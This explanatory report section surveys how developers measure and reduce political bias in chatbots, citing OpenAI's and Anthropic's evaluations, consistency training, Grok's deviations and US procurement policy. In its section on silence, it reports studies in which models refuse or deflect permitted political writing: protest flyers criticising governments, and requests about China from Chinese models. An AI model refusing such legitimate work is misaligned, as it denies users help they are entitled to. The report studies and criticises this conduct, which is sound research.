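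The method also assumes that the two subjects in a pair deserve equal treatment. This is reasonable for rent control and property rights, but less so for two politicians if one has a much worse record, because accurate answers would be less favorable to that politician. The researchers say their training affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone, but this depends on which positions the model that wrote the reference answers treated as contested.

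### OpenAI's evaluation

The makers of the most widely used chatbots have published less about their training than about their tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't used.

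A version of GPT-5 scored the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying it with charged language;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 for bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero. Bias appeared mainly in response to charged questions, and charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

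OpenAI doesn't explain what made GPT-5 less biased, so the result shows that a developer can reduce bias but not how. The company also graded its model with another version of the same model, which may miss the same biases. The questions were in American English, although OpenAI says early results from other regions show similar kinds of bias.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers concern subjects like recipes and spreadsheets, so the figure is a poor guide to bias in political conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same is true of ChatGPT, fewer than roughly 0.17% of its political answers would show signs of bias. That is still far below the Washington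 Post's results, probably because ordinary questions are milder, users don't impose a 30-word limit, and OpenAI defines bias differently.

The evaluation excludes answers based on web searches, which are an important part of political use. In tests that Anthropic ran before the 2026 midterm elections, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about candidates, voting and key races.

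### Anthropic's training and paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that since early 2024 the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss abortion, gun control and similar subjects without taking sides. The system prompt on Claude's website repeats the main points, but businesses that build on Claude can replace it and give the model a political viewpoint.

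Anthropic tested the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often the model refused.

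In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four roughly equal. The comparison wasn't perfectly fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view more often than the other models, but did so in only 46% of its answers. A high score for even-handedness therefore doesn't mean that a typical answer contained both sides. Many prompts ask for a persuasive essay or an argument, and a one-sided answer passes if the model would do equally well for the other side. The test is also in some tension with another of Claude's traits, which is not to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

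A Claude model might be biased when grading Claude, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. Their largest disagreement was about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

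Later scores are close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from humorous stories with a political point and from requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the model didn't become more even-handed by declining more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

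*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports a small outside check. The site attributes a score of 99% to Anthropic's newest models in October 2026. It wrote 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own and had another company's model grade the answers. Two Claude models passed between 34 and 36 pairs. This is consistent with the 99% score but can't confirm it, because a model that treats the sides evenly only 90% of the time would still have a small chance of passing all 36.

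Neither company has published results for the same model with and without its political training, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to that training. The best evidence of cause and effect therefore comes from Phan and colleagues' much smaller model.

### Changing the instructions, and the case of Grok

A developer can also ask for balance in the system prompt, without changing the model. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models. Many of the models gave more neutral answers when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers.

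Instructing a model to be even-handed seems to make it less helpful, a trade-off that training can avoid. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's public system prompt, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness fell by about as much. The models' responses about the two sides became more similar partly because the models helped both sides less. Consistency training improved both scores, though the researchers tested it on Qwen rather than Claude.

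The same tools can move a model away from neutrality. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, is the best-known owner who openly wants a different political stance. According to Chalmers University of Technology, he has said that he wants the model to be more in line with his own views. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models before Sweden's parliamentary election. The researchers gave them 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, such as whether to cut taxes, and compared more than 148,000 texts with the Swedish parties' positions. The models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

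The Swedish result is also some evidence that the other models are moderate beyond American politics. But as with questionnaires, a position near the middle can come from balanced texts or from a mixture of partisan ones. The comparison can't show whether Grok differs because of its training data, its post-training or its instructions.

Other tests of Grok gave conflicting results. It looked balanced in Stray and colleagues' survey but often left-leaning in the Washington Post's test. On Anthropic's question set, Grok 4 scored 96% in 2025, while Phan and colleagues measured 53% for Grok 4.3 in 2026. Different graders and settings may explain part of that drop. If most of it is real, Grok went from nearly even treatment to very uneven treatment within about a year.

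### Silence in place of balance

Post-training can also fail by teaching a model to decline political requests. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions. The Board asked ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, to write material criticizing governments and leaders, such as protest flyers and poems. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

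The models therefore gave the least help with criticising the governments that tolerate criticism least. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such speech laws apply, so the user's local law doesn't explain the refusals. The models may have learned to treat criticism of these governments as dangerous, or their developers may have trained them to be careful about countries where companies face legal pressure. The refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

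Filtering the pretraining data wouldn't obviously help. A model trained without text about a repressive government might comply with a request for a flyer protesting that government but have no accurate information to put in it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for a political pattern in the refusals of ten chat models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. They changed one detail of a request at a time. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Since only the country had changed, general caution can't explain the difference.

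The researchers also compared requests that express an opinion with requests that help people organise. Studies of Chinese censorship have found that the authorities tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress content that could lead to collective action. Similarly, the models refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. But they were less selective than the censors, because they also refused some plain criticism even though they could distinguish it from attempts to organise.

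Liu and colleagues warn that refusal rates give an incomplete picture. When prompted in Chinese, the models deflected requests more often than they refused outright, so a test that counts only refusals would miss these deflections. The models that refused most also weren't the hardest to get an answer from by rewording a request. The study can't establish that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, since models from different countries differ in training data and design as well as in post-training.

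Both tests reveal a gap in developers' paired tests, because a model can help American liberals and conservatives equally and still refuse to criticise certain foreign governments. Developers could check for this by pairing countries instead of parties, asking the model for the same flyer against a permissive government and a restrictive one.

### What the US government asks for

American policy gives developers a commercial reason to work on neutrality. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. It applies only to government purchases.

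Vought's later guidance to the agencies describes neutral tools that do not manipulate "responses". That wording concerns what a model writes, so a developer could presumably satisfy it through post-training without removing anything from the pretraining data.

### Even-handedness training and filtering compared

Post-training is much cheaper to try than filtering. Phan and colleagues needed about 1,000 prompts and a finished model. Filtering adds little to the cost of pretraining a new model, but a developer has to pretrain again to correct a bad filter.

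Post-training is also easier to undo than data filtering, which helps the developer but makes the result less secure. A LoRA correction is separate from the original parameters, so a developer can remove it if it causes problems. Anyone who downloads an open model can do the same, or train the model further in another direction. Nobody can undo data filtering this way, though further training can gradually teach the model what was left out. Users can't retrain a closed model, so the main threats to its balance are the system prompt and the developer's next update.

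Consistency training is also more precise than filtering. It rewards the behaviour the developer wants, such as writing equally strong essays for and against rent control, whereas filtering removes facts needed for such essays along with opinions. Consistency training can still fall short, because the reward depends on another model's estimate of the midpoint, and because a model may learn to be even-handed about American parties but not about foreign governments.

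Filtering and post-training are more evenly matched on openness. A developer can publish a filter's rules, as Tilde did, so that outsiders can see which websites and topics it excludes. But outsiders can't measure what is left unless the corpus is public too, and most companies keep theirs secret. Post-training data is usually just as secret, but the results of post-training are easier to check because anyone can put paired questions to a chatbot. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions for others to use.

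Such checks soon go out of date because developers keep releasing new versions and changing their system prompts. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Engler and Danaé Metaxa (2026) argue that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand how AI systems affect politics and have a say in it. A filtered model would also need monitoring, because its answers would still depend on post-training and instructions that the developer can change at any time.
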